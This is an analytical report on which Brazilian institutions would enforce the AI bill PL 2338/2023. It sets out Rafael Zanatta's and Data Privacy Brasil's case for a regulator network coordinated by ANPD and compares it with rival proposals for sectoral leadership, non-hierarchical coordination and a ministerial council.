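# Rafael Zanatta on which institutions should enforce AI rules in Brazil

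## Zanatta, the AI bill and the regulators it would bring together

Rafael Zanatta is a Brazilian legal scholar and the executive director of Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society organisation that works on data protection and digital rights. He supports the enforcement plan in Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023. Under this plan, called the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), the federal bodies that already regulate telecoms, health products, banking and other sectors would each supervise AI in their own field. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate them and take charge of activities that have no regulator, so Brazil would not set up a new AI regulator. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, which was still examining it at the last public report, in August 2026.

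### Zanatta and Data Privacy Brasil

Zanatta came to AI from consumer law and data protection. According to his Data Privacy Brasil biography, he coordinated the digital rights programme at Idec, a consumer protection institute, led projects at the research centre InternetLab and did research at the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas. He holds a doctorate from the University of São Paulo and is now a postdoctoral researcher at its law school. His 2023 book, *Collective Protection of Personal Data in Brazil*, is about protecting the data rights of whole groups rather than leaving each person to complain alone. Mariana Rielli, who signed the main text discussed below with him, was co-executive director of Data Privacy Brasil from July 2023 to July 2026.

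Data Privacy Brasil began as a training school in 2018, added a research association in 2020 and merged the two in 2026. It has ties to both the bill and ANPD, the proposed coordinator. Its co-founder Bruno Bioni sat on the commission of jurists that drafted the bill's first version, and now sits on the National Data Protection Council, which advises ANPD. The organisation has also run training programmes for ANPD. It has a stake in the bill's success, though that doesn't make its arguments wrong.

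Much of what the organisation has published on the SIA does not carry Zanatta's name, so the best evidence of his views is what he has signed or said himself. The main example is *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, which Zanatta and Rielli (2024) published between the Senate committee's vote and the floor vote, although its wording is not his alone.

Collective texts are weaker evidence of Zanatta's own views. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), a submission to the Chamber written by the research team, sets out the position of an organisation he was then helping to run. He is unlikely to have opposed its main demands, but he might not defend every sentence. A legal opinion on the SIA that Data Privacy Brasil (2025) commissioned and released that November is weaker evidence still. It answers a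 list of set questions, including whether ANPD's role in unregulated activities conflicts with a proposed power to set parameters that other regulators must follow. The questions are a fair guide to the organisation's concerns, but the answers are the views of whoever wrote the opinion.

### From the commission of jurists to the Chamber

According to *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024), the bill began outside Congress with the commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco used most of the commission's draft for PL 2338/2023. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes led the commission. In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to examine all its pending AI bills together. Senator Eduardo Gomes became the rapporteur, the member who studies the amendments and proposes the text for a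 vote.

Gomes wrote several versions of the text. The Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress, lists reports or supplements on 7 June, 18 June, 4 July, 28 November and 3 December 2024. The committee approved the text on 5 December, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December in a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without a count. Four senators recorded their opposition. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

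A special committee of the Câmara dos Deputados took up the bill, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Its *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025) set out three stages: public hearings, a written report, then debate and a vote in the committee. The hearings went roughly to plan. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve between 20 May and 30 September 2025.

The report has taken much longer. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. He said that Ribeiro had not finished the report, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate, where the bill must return if the deputies change it. The government has also proposed a companion bill on the SIA, PL 6237/2025, which Jornal Empresas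 & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to consider alongside the Senate's.

Ribeiro was still rapporteur on 25 August 2026, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). He appears not to have released a report by early December. So the Senate text remains the only version that either house has approved, and it is unclear which body the Chamber would put in charge.

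### How a single authority gave way to a network

Brazilian legislators had tried two opposite approaches before they arrived at the SIA. PL 21/2020, an earlier bill from the Chamber, left AI entirely to the sectoral bodies with technical competence in each field, while the original PL 2338/2023 gave the central role to one "competent authority". According to Gomes's summary, the 2023 bill required companies to report serious incidents to that authority, whereas article 42 of the later text sends those reports to the regulator of the sector concerned.

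Zanatta and Rielli write that the senators abandoned the centralised authority in June and July 2024 in favour of a system built on existing regulators, but the drafts point to an earlier date. Senado Federal minutes record that Gomes presented a preliminary text to the committee in the spring, and ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024), a response from a technology policy institute, dates that presentation to 24 April. ANPD's *PL 2338* (2024), a set of staff comments from May, describes the text as a hybrid model that joined the powers of bodies such as Anatel, the telecoms regulator, and the Central Bank under one coordinating authority. It also quotes the draft's definition of that authority, which already names the SIA.

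The network therefore dates from 24 April 2024 at the latest. Zanatta and Rielli may have had the formal reports in mind, since Gomes filed the first on 7 June and had offered the April text only as a preliminary draft for comment. The slip does not affect their argument, but it matters for working out which pressures produced the model, because the lobbying of that June and July came too late to have caused it.

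It is harder to say who was responsible for the hybrid model. Zanatta and Rielli emphasize the role of business, which wanted to keep power from concentrating in a new state agency. ANPD traced the idea to its own 2023 analysis of the bill. Both accounts could be true, and both parties stood to gain. Companies would keep the regulators they knew, and ANPD was a candidate for coordinator. The April text had left the choice of coordinator to the federal government, and ANPD argued in its comments that it was the most suitable body. By 3 December the bill named ANPD as coordinator.

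### Who does what in the SIA

The version of 3 December, which Gomes sets out article by article in *Complementação de Voto*, describes the design most fully. The Senate amended the bill twice more before passing it. Zanatta and Rielli list the main changes of 5 December, which concerned online content, freedom of expression and generative AI. On 10 December the Senate floor adjusted the wording of article 44, on a public database of high-risk systems. Neither the changes they list nor the floor adjustment includes the articles that divide power among the regulators.

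Article 45 gives the SIA four parts. The first is ANPD, the coordinating authority, which became a regulatory agency through a change in the law in 2025 and 2026. The second is the sectoral regulators, whose exact list the federal government would set later. Zanatta and Rielli mention Anatel, the Central Bank, Anvisa (health products), Anac (civil aviation) and Aneel (electricity). The other two parts are advisory. CRIA, a permanent council for cooperation between regulators, would draft guidelines, commission studies and suggest actions. CECIA, a committee of experts and scientists, would give technical and scientific guidance. One senator wanted to add three representatives of business confederations. Gomes refused, arguing that the SIA exists to coordinate public bodies, not to represent interests.

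Rule-making follows a split between the general and the specific. Under article 46, ANPD issues general rules on AI for the whole country. Working with the other members of the SIA, it also issues binding rules on three subjects:

- what information organisations must publish about their use of AI
- how they must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, the analysis of effects on fundamental rights that the bill requires for high-risk systems
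- how they must report serious incidents

Under article 48, each sectoral regulator writes the specific rules for its own field, which must follow ANPD's general rules. It also supervises and punishes within the powers existing law gives it.

The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, so much depends on which systems count as high-risk. Article 14 lists twelve areas of use, among them hiring, access to essential services, medical diagnosis and border control. The list is too coarse to apply directly. For example, "applications in health to assist diagnosis" could cover anything from a scheduling aid to a program that reads X-rays. Someone has to decide case by case, and article 16 gives most of that work to the sectoral regulators. They list what does and does not count as high-risk in their markets, and they receive and analyse the impact assessments. Their views on technical and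 sector-specific matters are to have "prevailing" force. A company that thinks its system is not high-risk petitions them. ANPD issues general guidance about effects on rights and publishes the combined list. The classification rules can change only after public participation and an analysis of the regulatory impact.

A company that sells software for reading X-rays, for example, would deal mainly with Anvisa, assuming the product falls within Anvisa's remit. Anvisa would decide whether this kind of software is high-risk, and the company would share its impact assessment with Anvisa, following a procedure set by ANPD. Any serious harm the software caused would also be reported to Anvisa. ANPD would be less directly involved, but article 49 allows it to audit a high-risk system or order an audit, and to investigate jointly with the sectoral regulator. Under article 12, it can also order that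 a system be reclassified, in collaboration with the regulator concerned.

Article 49 gives ANPD two further powers that apply across sectors. It can demand details from any public body that develops or uses AI, and it can accredit research institutions to receive data for audits and studies. The same article requires every member of the SIA to give Cade, the competition authority, any information that could matter for competition law. It also lets Cade order developers of high-risk systems to open their training data when Cade has concrete signs of an infringement.

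Suppose a chain of clothing shops uses software to screen job applicants. Hiring is on the high-risk list, but retail has no federal regulator of its own, so article 47 makes ANPD the "residual regulator", with full power to write rules, supervise and punish. This role is much bigger than coordination because it covers every economic activity without a specific regulator, and it drew the most direct attack on the design in the Senate. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus proposed to delete the power, which appears in both article 46 and article 47, calling it a duplication and an undue concentration of authority. Senator Marcos Rogério also wanted to remove article 47. Gomes recorded Portinho's and Mecias de Jesus's proposals as partly accepted but kept both provisions, saying that they filled a gap and took no powers from other bodies.

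The bill may not close the gap entirely. Article 47 assigns cases to ANPD by economic activity, while article 48 limits each sectoral regulator to the powers it already has by law. Banking is a regulated activity, so ANPD's residual power would not seem to apply to a bank that screens job applicants with the same software as the clothing chain. But the Central Bank's powers concern the financial system, and recruitment does not fit easily within them. ANPD could still issue general rules and order an audit, but the articles do not make clear who would write the specific rules for the bank's hiring software or punish a breach.

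The bill also leaves unclear how disagreements between regulators would be resolved. Suppose Anvisa decided that a type of diagnostic software was not high-risk, and ANPD thought that patients' rights required the opposite. ANPD could cite the article that requires sectoral regulators to observe its general rules, while Anvisa could cite the one under which its own decisions prevail on technical matters. ANPD must use its power to reclassify a system "in collaboration" with the sectoral regulator, but the text does not explain what happens if that regulator declines to collaborate. The bill allows ANPD to sign agreements with other regulators on how to share their powers, but both sides must be willing, and CRIA can only make suggestions.

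## Zanatta's case for a network of regulators with a strong coordinator

Zanatta's signed argument for the SIA takes up only a few paragraphs of a long review of the bill. Zanatta and Rielli argue that Brazil already has bodies that can supervise AI, so the law should build on them. The SIA would strengthen these regulators' existing powers. ANPD would coordinate them, cover unregulated activities, and represent Brazil in international AI bodies.

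Zanatta and Rielli argue that a general AI law can coexist with separate regulators, quoting a 2023 study that Bruno Bioni and two colleagues wrote for Data Privacy Brasil, which says that "a general law does not exclude but rather creates space for sectoral regulation". The general law sets the same basic rights and duties everywhere, and each regulator adds what its own field needs. This suits the bill's approach to risk, because a company's duties grow with the harm its system could do, and judging that harm takes knowledge of the field, such as how doctors use a scan or how a bank decides on a loan. Zanatta and Rielli don't draw that connection themselves, but it is probably the best reason for their design. Palma's *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (2025), which Data Privacy Brasil commissioned, similarly argues that uses of AI are too varied for one agency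 to understand them all.

Zanatta and Rielli also wanted the coordinator to have real power. Days before the Senate's floor vote, they warned that senators might delete the provisions that let ANPD intervene, and that this "could remove the regulatory and supervisory capacity of the SIA". They reported pressure to weaken article 15, which lets the authorities identify new high-risk uses, and thought the federal government might be supporting that effort. They did not discuss what should happen when ANPD and a sectoral regulator disagree, a problem Data Privacy Brasil took up the following year.

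### Is the European Union more centralised?

Zanatta and Rielli present the SIA as an alternative to the European Union, which they say chose "a centralizing model" with its AI Office. This overstates the contrast, because the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 leaves much of the enforcement to the member states. Each state must name at least one market surveillance authority, a body that checks whether products on sale meet the law. If the AI is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, the existing authority for that product normally supervises it. Financial supervisors normally oversee high-risk AI that banks use in providing financial services. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, mainly supervises general-purpose models, the large models that companies can adapt to many tasks.

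A program that reads X-rays would therefore go to a medical regulator in Portugal, much as it would go to Anvisa in Brazil. The two systems may also treat general-purpose models similarly. Brazil has no sectoral regulator for the companies that develop them, so ANPD, as residual regulator, would presumably oversee them as a single body there too.

The contrast with the EU is more accurate on which uses count as high-risk, where Brazil would be less centralised. In the EU, the Act itself lists these uses and the Commission can amend the list. The Senate text also has a list, but sectoral regulators would decide which systems fall under it. Data Privacy Brasil later wanted ANPD to be able to override this power, among others.

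### The problem of overlapping powers

Data Privacy Brasil criticised the SIA in its September 2025 submission to the Chamber, which names Bioni, Rielli and Zanatta as the organisation's directors. The research team argues that the Senate text gives ANPD and the sectoral regulators conflicting powers. The team expects this to produce too many rules, some of them contradictory, and to leave companies unsure which to follow.

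The best evidence for this is article 25, on algorithmic impact assessments. One paragraph requires ANPD to set general criteria for the assessments and how often companies must update them. The next requires each sectoral regulator to regulate the criteria and the frequency of updates. Suppose the Central Bank told banks to update their assessments every two years, and ANPD later required updates every year. The Central Bank would have to rewrite its rule, and banks that had planned around it would have to change their plans.

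The team also thinks the authorities will be slow to enforce the duty if companies must wait for their own regulator to explain how to do an assessment. Companies with a fast regulator would also face the full rules sooner than companies with a slow one, which the team considers unequal treatment. It therefore proposes to write a minimum method into the law, with four stages: preparation, identifying the risks, reducing them and monitoring. ANPD would then set the general criteria before any sectoral regulator could deal with the details.

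Two paragraphs of article 25 clearly overlap, but the broader prediction of contradictory rules across the whole system is less certain. The team gives no example of Brazilian regulators clashing in this way, and article 48 already requires sectoral rules to follow ANPD's general ones. Most conflicts over rules should therefore end in ANPD's favour even without amendments, although regulators and companies might waste time resolving them.

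### What Data Privacy Brasil would change

The amendments cover much more than impact assessments. They remain proposals because the Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Under the Senate text, a sectoral regulator can write AI rules at any time, provided the rules are consistent with any general rules from ANPD. Data Privacy Brasil would let sectoral regulators write specific rules only on the basis of parameters that ANPD has already set. This would prevent the double work described above, but it could move the delay from the sectoral regulators to ANPD. Another of the amendments would require ANPD to hold a public consultation and a hearing and analyse the regulatory impact before issuing any rule. If that took two years, Anvisa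 might have to wait that long to write a rule on diagnostic software, even if it already knew what the rule should require. The proposal sets no deadline for ANPD and has no exception for urgent risks.

Under the proposal, ANPD would have "priority" in opening enforcement proceedings and could invite sectoral regulators to join when it thought this necessary. The Senate text lets ANPD investigate high-risk systems together with the sectoral regulators, but gives neither side priority. The proposal doesn't define "priority". It could mean that ANPD chooses first which cases to take, or that a sectoral regulator must stop its own case once ANPD opens one. Without a definition, companies could face two proceedings over the same conduct.

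Sectoral regulators would send ANPD their lists of high-risk systems, and ANPD could revise the classifications on its own initiative or on request. At present, ANPD can order a reclassification only in collaboration with the sectoral regulator.

This amendment does not fit well with the rest of article 16. The proposed version keeps the clause that gives sectoral regulators' decisions "prevailing" force on technical and sector-specific matters. That clause covers making the high-risk lists, so Anvisa's list would prevail even though ANPD could change it. One solution would be to let Anvisa prevail on medical questions, such as how often a program misses a tumour, and ANPD on questions of rights, such as whether it misses more tumours in Black patients. But a decision about risk usually involves both, and the amendment does not limit ANPD's review to rights.

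The amendment on interpretation would probably settle such disputes in ANPD's favour. ANPD would have the final administrative decision on what the law means, on its own powers and on cases the law does not cover. It could decide how far "prevailing" force extends, and a regulator or company that disagreed would have to go to court. The team says it modelled some of ANPD's new duties on Brazil's data protection law, which already gives ANPD a final say of this kind. But ANPD is the central authority for that law, whereas several regulators would enforce the AI law. ANPD would also be ruling on disputes to which it was a party.

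Sectoral regulators would have to publish an annual report on their work, as ANPD already must under the Senate text. The change is modest but useful, because one member of a network can easily do little without anyone noticing. The team would also give sectoral regulators new duties, including regular audits of data standards to find bias.

The Senate text leaves Cade, the competition authority, outside the SIA. The team would make it a full member, as Cade had suggested. It argues that Cade knows many markets, and that the bill does not explain how Cade and the SIA would share data or coordinate their inspections. Gomes justified keeping business confederations out by describing the SIA as a way to coordinate public bodies. Cade is a public body, so including it would fit his reasoning.

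The team would also require regulators to consider the effect on competition before approving a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new systems for a limited time under relaxed rules. Cade's main example is pricing software. It can help small firms compete, but self-learning programs may also affect competition in ways that the authorities do not yet understand well.

Any regulator in the SIA could ask for a joint investigation of a high-risk system, but the others involved would have to agree. The regulators could get remote access to the system's documentation and training data if they needed it for the investigation, limited it to the minimum and kept the data secure. Requiring consent respects each regulator's independence, but it also means a reluctant regulator could block a joint investigation, so ANPD's priority in opening its own proceedings would matter most in those cases.

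The Senate text specifies very little about the committee of experts and scientists (CECIA) beyond its purpose, to guide and supervise AI development "technically and scientifically". Data Privacy Brasil would make it an advisory body with members from government, science, business and civil society, chosen with attention to regional, gender and racial diversity. The committee could hold public hearings, carry out studies and suggest action to ANPD, which would have to provide a permanent secretariat and a budget.

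A wider membership could help the regulators hear from people affected by AI, and the secretariat would make the committee less likely to exist without doing any work. However, the committee would be funded by the authority it was supposed to advise, and might be slow to criticise it. The proposal also conflicts with Gomes's view that the SIA should not represent different interests. Data Privacy Brasil has its own interest in the proposal, because organisations like it would be obvious candidates for the civil society seats.

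Together, the amendments would make the SIA considerably more centralised than the version that Zanatta and Rielli praised in 2024. This does not show that Zanatta changed his mind, because in December 2024 he and Rielli were urging senators to pass a bill days before the vote, which was a poor moment to list its faults. They also already wanted to protect ANPD's power to intervene. The later text is collective and does not show which of the new powers Zanatta himself argued for. Palma, whose opinion came out two months later, wanted a coordinator with no hierarchical authority over the other regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a power to revise their decisions.

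### A diagnostic tool under Anvisa

Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, and that Anvisa has authority over it. The amendments would change who does what as follows:

| Task | Senate text | With the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | ANPD writes the general rules and Anvisa the specific ones | The same, but Anvisa must wait for ANPD's parameters |
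| Classifying the program | Anvisa decides; ANPD can reclassify in collaboration with Anvisa | Anvisa decides; ANPD can revise the decision alone |
| Investigating | Anvisa investigates; ANPD can audit a high-risk system, or investigate it with Anvisa | ANPD has priority and can invite Anvisa to join |
| Punishing | Anvisa, under its existing powers | Anvisa keeps its powers, but it is unclear who punishes if ANPD opens the case |

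Suppose Anvisa decides that the program is not high-risk, because a radiologist checks every image. Patients' groups then complain that tired radiologists tend to accept the program's answer, and that the program misses more tumours in women than in men.

Under the Senate text, Anvisa's decision would mean that the company did not have to carry out an impact assessment. ANPD's power to investigate jointly with Anvisa covers only high-risk systems. Its power to audit covers those and systems with "relevant legal effects", and a missed tumour may not count as a legal effect. ANPD could try to have the program reclassified, but it would need Anvisa's collaboration. It could still act under the data protection law if the company had misused patients' data, but that would not help much if the only problem was that the program was less accurate for women.

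The amendments are meant to solve this problem for ANPD, but their wording may not achieve it. They let ANPD review a sectoral regulator's classification of a list or system "as high-risk". Read literally, that could cover only decisions that a program is high-risk, not decisions that it isn't. The team clearly wants ANPD to check the sectoral lists, and ANPD could use its final say on interpretation to read the clause broadly. It would be safer to write that ANPD can review both kinds of decision.

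If ANPD reopened the case, it would have to give the company a chance to defend itself. The amendment gives Anvisa no similar right to be heard, which is strange because the team cites Anvisa's health expertise as a reason for the regulators to cooperate. ANPD may well be better placed to notice discrimination, but it would need medical knowledge to judge whether the difference in missed tumours came from the program, the X-ray machines or the way the disease develops. The law could keep the outside check and still draw on Anvisa's knowledge if it required ANPD to consult Anvisa and publish its reasons for disagreeing.

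### A CV-screening tool with no obvious regulator

If the chain of clothing shops that screens job applicants used another company's software to rank them by their CVs, ANPD would be the residual regulator. It would write the general and specific rules, decide which hiring tools count as high-risk, investigate complaints and punish breaches. The amendments would not change this, because ANPD would have no other regulator to share the work with.

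Under the Senate text, a company may carry out a preliminary assessment of its system's risk but does not have to. Gomes had turned this from a duty into good practice to reduce the burden on business. Data Privacy Brasil would make it compulsory again, and would also require public participation in impact assessments unless ANPD allowed an exception. Both changes could matter for hiring software. Rejected applicants rarely know why they failed, or even that a program ranked them, so ANPD would get few useful complaints and would depend heavily on what companies found out about their own systems.

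It is doubtful that the Ministry of Labour could be a sectoral regulator for hiring tools, though it might seem a natural choice. The bill defines sectoral regulators as federal bodies that regulate specific sectors, as Palma notes, and the ministry deals with employment in all of them. The federal government will draw up the list of sectoral regulators and might still try to include the ministry. The Senate text has the ministry help the SIA write guidelines on AI and work, which is much less than a power to regulate.

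The case gets harder if the software company also sells to a bank, because the Senate text does not make clear who would regulate a bank's hiring software. Data Privacy Brasil would not change the article on ANPD's residual role, but ANPD could claim the bank's hiring software by using its final say on its own powers and on cases the law does not cover. That would close the gap, but only after ANPD had ruled on the limits of its own authority, and the Central Bank might object. The EU has a simpler rule, under which financial supervisors oversee the high-risk AI that banks use in direct connection with their financial services, and another authority oversees hiring software. A similar clause in the Brazilian bill would have ANPD regulate the hiring software of both the bank and the clothing chain, without giving ANPD the final word on everything else.

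## Three other answers to who should be in charge

All the main alternatives to Zanatta's plan would let Brazil's existing regulators keep overseeing AI. They differ from his plan on who should make the final decision when regulators disagree, and some also differ on who should cover activities that have no regulator. Zanatta's organisation would give both jobs to ANPD. The alternatives would leave the final decision to the sectoral regulators, government mediators or a council of ministers.

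### Letting the sectoral regulators lead

Zanatta and Rielli wrote that business had resisted a powerful central agency. At the Chamber's hearing on 16 September 2025, however, a telecoms regulator, a government official and an academic argued for a weaker coordinator. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025) summarised the hearing for the deputies in *Informação Técnica*.

Dora Kaufman, an academic who studies the social effects of AI, had the most complete plan. Sectoral agencies would make the final decisions about AI in their own fields. Ministries would set up departments to regulate everything else, so the Ministry of Labour would presumably regulate the clothing chain's CV-screening tool. The members of the SIA would elect one member as coordinator for two years, only to harmonise rules and share good practice.

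Kaufman mainly argues that no central agency, including ANPD, could know enough about so many sectors. In slides that the Câmara dos Deputados published, she adds that ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which most uses of AI do not involve. That may be true of AI in general, but it is less convincing for the uses that the bill treats as high-risk. Hiring, medical diagnosis and border control nearly always involve personal data.

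Kaufman also thinks the Senate text gives ANPD tasks that need knowledge of the sector, such as classifying risks and approving codes of conduct. She is only partly right, because sectoral regulators already classify risks in their fields, and Palma, who went through the bill's powers one by one, found that they also approve codes of conduct there. The Senate text is therefore closer to Kaufman's plan than she suggests. The main differences are ANPD's general rules and its role as residual regulator.

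Alexandre Freire, a member of Anatel's board, asked the deputies to drop the idea of a single supervisory authority. He argued that only a sectoral agency knows when to act against a company. He gave the example of data centres, which none of the telecoms, electricity and water agencies can regulate alone. The law on regulatory agencies already allows them to issue joint rules. Hermano Barros Tercius, from the Ministry of Communications, wanted sectoral agencies to prevail over the coordinator on specific points. Both men were defending the powers of their own institutions, or of agencies close to them, though they also know the sector well.

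The data centre example does not really support a weak coordinator. Agencies can issue a joint rule only if they agree. If the electricity agency wanted strict limits on power use and Anatel wanted data centres built quickly, the power to write joint rules would not resolve their disagreement.

The two business speakers at the hearing were more concerned with how much the law would regulate than with who would enforce it. Marcos Ferrari, the head of the telecoms association Conexis, praised Anatel for simplifying its rules and warned against adding to the sector's burden. His amendments would exclude telecoms from the law, along with any AI that uses only a company's internal operational data. Jonathan Goudinho of IBM wanted the law to set minimum standards for vague terms such as "harmful potential", which would leave regulators less discretion.

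Other companies may want a strong coordinator, so business probably does not have a single view on the question. In a list of business priorities, ABES (2025), the association of Brazilian software companies, called for consistent rules across sectors because redundant rules raise costs and stretch companies' resources. It also wanted a stronger ANPD that could finish its pending regulations. ABES was not taking a position on the SIA there, but its reasoning also applies to the SIA. A software company that sells to hospitals, banks and shops would benefit from one set of rules, while a phone company that deals mostly with Anatel has less to gain from a second authority.

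Data Privacy Brasil also starts from the sectoral regulators' expertise, but concludes that they need a coordinator that can stop them from contradicting each other. Its submission to the Chamber dates from the same month as the hearing and does not respond to Kaufman's plan. The ministries are probably the weakest part of that plan. Several would have to build AI teams from nothing, and Kaufman's slides make training a precondition. Ministers also change with the government, and could tell their departments to go easy on a favoured industry.

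Kaufman described the leading role of sectoral agencies as a consensus of the earlier hearings. In its research report on the hearings, which does not represent the organisation's own position, Data Privacy Brasil concluded more modestly that the hearings pointed to a Brazilian approach, distinct from American self-regulation and from the more centralised European model. This conclusion leaves open how strong the coordinator should be.

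The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was undecided too. He told the hearing that the law must make clear who is in charge, and that a coordinator without force could be ineffective. This is close to Data Privacy Brasil's view. But he also suggested that the agencies might take turns on a council with the power to make decisions, which is closer to Kaufman's.

### Coordinating without giving orders

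Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma, a professor of administrative law, wrote her legal opinion at the request of Data Privacy Brasil, through Bruno Bioni. She rejects a "super agency" as unworkable because AI's uses are too varied, from monitoring dams to controlling motorway traffic. No single body would have the budget to regulate them all well, and companies might find it easier to capture one powerful agency than many.

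Palma still wants a dedicated coordinator, but one that doesn't outrank the other regulators. Article 4 of the Senate text already moves toward this by defining the SIA as a system without hierarchical subordination. Data Privacy Brasil proposes changes to the bill's definitions but not to this one, which makes it harder to justify letting ANPD revise other regulators' decisions.

Palma keeps the bill's split between general and specific rules. The time a company has to explain an automated decision would be a matter for a general rule, and the way to test a program that reads X-rays a matter for a specific one. The trouble is that the Senate text does not define a general rule, so ANPD could use the label for almost anything. Palma would therefore limit ANPD's general rules to four purposes:

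- cases that the law itself specifies
- minimum uniformity in how people exercise their rights under the bill
- coordination of the SIA
- safeguards, for example against systemic risks or in emergencies

The Senate text leaves open what "in collaboration" means. Palma reads it as a duty to consult the other regulators, after which ANPD decides alone, and she would write that definition into the law. If she is right, ANPD could reclassify the X-ray program even if Anvisa objected, which is surprising because ANPD coordinates the other regulators without outranking them. For joint investigations, she thinks all the regulators must agree, because the bill requires them to act together.

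Unlike Kaufman, Palma would keep ANPD as the residual regulator. She argues that if the law left gaps, a government could free an industry from AI rules by abolishing that industry's regulator.

#### Three tools for cooperation

Palma's first tool is a shared agenda. ANPD would run a public website listing every AI rule that SIA members were planning or writing. Other members could comment when work on a rule began and again on the new draft after the public consultation. Their comments would not be binding, but they could reveal a conflict before the rule took effect. The regulators could then write one rule together, with a general part from ANPD and a special part from the sectoral regulator. They could also use each other's impact analyses. The agenda would also push regulators to follow a formal process. Palma cites a survey by the law school FGV Direito Rio, which found that federal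 agencies had issued 50.1% of their rules without first analysing the regulatory impact.

Her second tool is the coordinated decision. Since 2021, federal law has allowed three or more public bodies to decide a matter together, but Palma knows of no case of this happening. She proposes a simpler version for two or more regulators and CRIA. They would present their positions, debate them, choose the priority questions and record what they agreed. Any consensus would have to appear in the resulting rules. This could work well for clearing up misunderstandings between regulators, but it would not help much with substantive disagreements.

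For those cases, Palma suggests an appeal that suspends the disputed rule. A sectoral regulator could challenge an ANPD rule that was not really general, harmed its sector or created too much bureaucracy. ANPD could challenge a sectoral rule that contradicted its general rules or broke an agreement between them. If the appeal failed, the dispute could go to one of two chambers of the Attorney General's Office, the federal government's legal service. The idea comes from April 2024 proposals by a public law group at the Fundação Getulio Vargas.

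The appeals procedure matters most for deciding who has the last word, but it is the least developed of Palma's tools. She drafts articles for the shared agenda and the coordinated decision but not for appeals, so adding her amendments to the bill would not create the procedure. She sets no deadline for the mediators and does not explain what happens if they fail. A regulator that disliked a rule could delay it for months by appealing. The procedure also covers rules rather than individual decisions, so it might not apply to a dispute about one company's program.

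#### How her proposals fit the September amendments

Palma agrees with some of Data Privacy Brasil's amendments but rejects the idea behind the strongest ones:

| September 2025 amendment | Palma's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral regulators write rules only on the basis of ANPD's parameters | ANPD's general rules bind them, but on fewer subjects, and its guidelines are only advice | Softens |
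| ANPD can revise high-risk lists and classifications | ANPD can reclassify a system after consulting the sectoral regulator, but sectoral regulators control the lists | Supports in part |
| ANPD has priority in opening investigations | Sectoral regulators lead enforcement in their fields, and joint investigations need everyone's agreement | Contradicts |
| ANPD has the final administrative say on what the law means | Agencies interpret the law in their sectors, and disputes over rules can go to mediation | Contradicts |
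| ANPD provides staff and money for CECIA | CECIA is attached to ANPD, partly to settle who supports it | Supports |

In one respect, she would give ANPD less power than the Senate text does. Article 50 of that text has ANPD set the procedure and criteria for punishing breaches of the law. Palma would limit this to ANPD's own cases or share the power with the sectoral regulators, because agencies already have their own rules on penalties and a uniform set would interfere with their independence. The drawback is that two companies could receive quite different fines for the same breach.

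Data Privacy Brasil's September amendments handle the two overlapping paragraphs of article 25, on algorithmic impact assessments, better than Palma does. She lists one paragraph among ANPD's exclusive powers and the other among the sectoral regulators' exclusive powers, although overlapping powers can't both be exclusive, and she proposes no change to the article. Her shared agenda might reveal the conflict earlier, but the amendments would establish who goes first.

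### Putting ministers at the top

In December 2025 the federal government sent Congress its own bill on the SIA, PL 6237/2025. Marques Junior (2025) circulated the text at the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros, a lawyers' institute, with a memorandum from the ministers responsible for management, justice and presidential communications. The ministers argue that the state must both encourage AI and limit its harms, which requires coordinating its many bodies. A data protection agency is not an obvious choice to set policy on jobs, industry and national sovereignty. The bill would also leave existing regulators in charge of their own sectors.

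There is also a democratic argument for the government's plan. How far to relax the rules for start-ups, for example, is partly a political choice, and ministers answer to an elected president.

#### Why the government needed its own bill

Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise bodies of the federal executive. A law that breaks this rule has what Brazilian lawyers call a defect of initiative, and the courts can strike it down even if the president has signed it. PL 2338/2023, which began in the Senate, only "authorises" the executive to establish the SIA, perhaps to avoid this problem, but articles 53 and 54 create CRIA and CECIA directly, and other articles give ANPD new duties. CGI.br (2026), the committee that sets guidelines for the internet in Brazil, explains the separate government bill as a way to avoid the defect.

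That explains why the president had to propose a bill, but not why the bill puts ministers at the top. The government could have proposed the Senate's version of the SIA unchanged.

#### What the council and ANPD would do

The government's bill makes the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA) the highest body in the SIA. The council's members would be the heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD, so ANPD could have one seat in six. The council would approve strategic guidelines for regulating AI, and ANPD and the sectoral regulators would have to implement them. It would also set guidelines for coordinating the sectoral regulators' powers, and could require regulators to consider updating the high-risk categories. It would have to consult the other members of the SIA before approving guidelines, but their advice would not bind it.

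ANPD would keep a substantial role, issuing binding general rules, publishing the combined list of high-risk uses and remaining the residual regulator, with a remit that covers social as well as economic activities. But it would lose some of its power over regulated sectors. Marques Junior's copy of the government bill lets the sectoral regulators audit and reclassify systems, and gives ANPD those powers only where it is the residual regulator. ANPD itself could therefore not reclassify the X-ray program. It could propose a new high-risk category or investigate jointly with Anvisa, and joint investigations would no longer be limited to high-risk systems.

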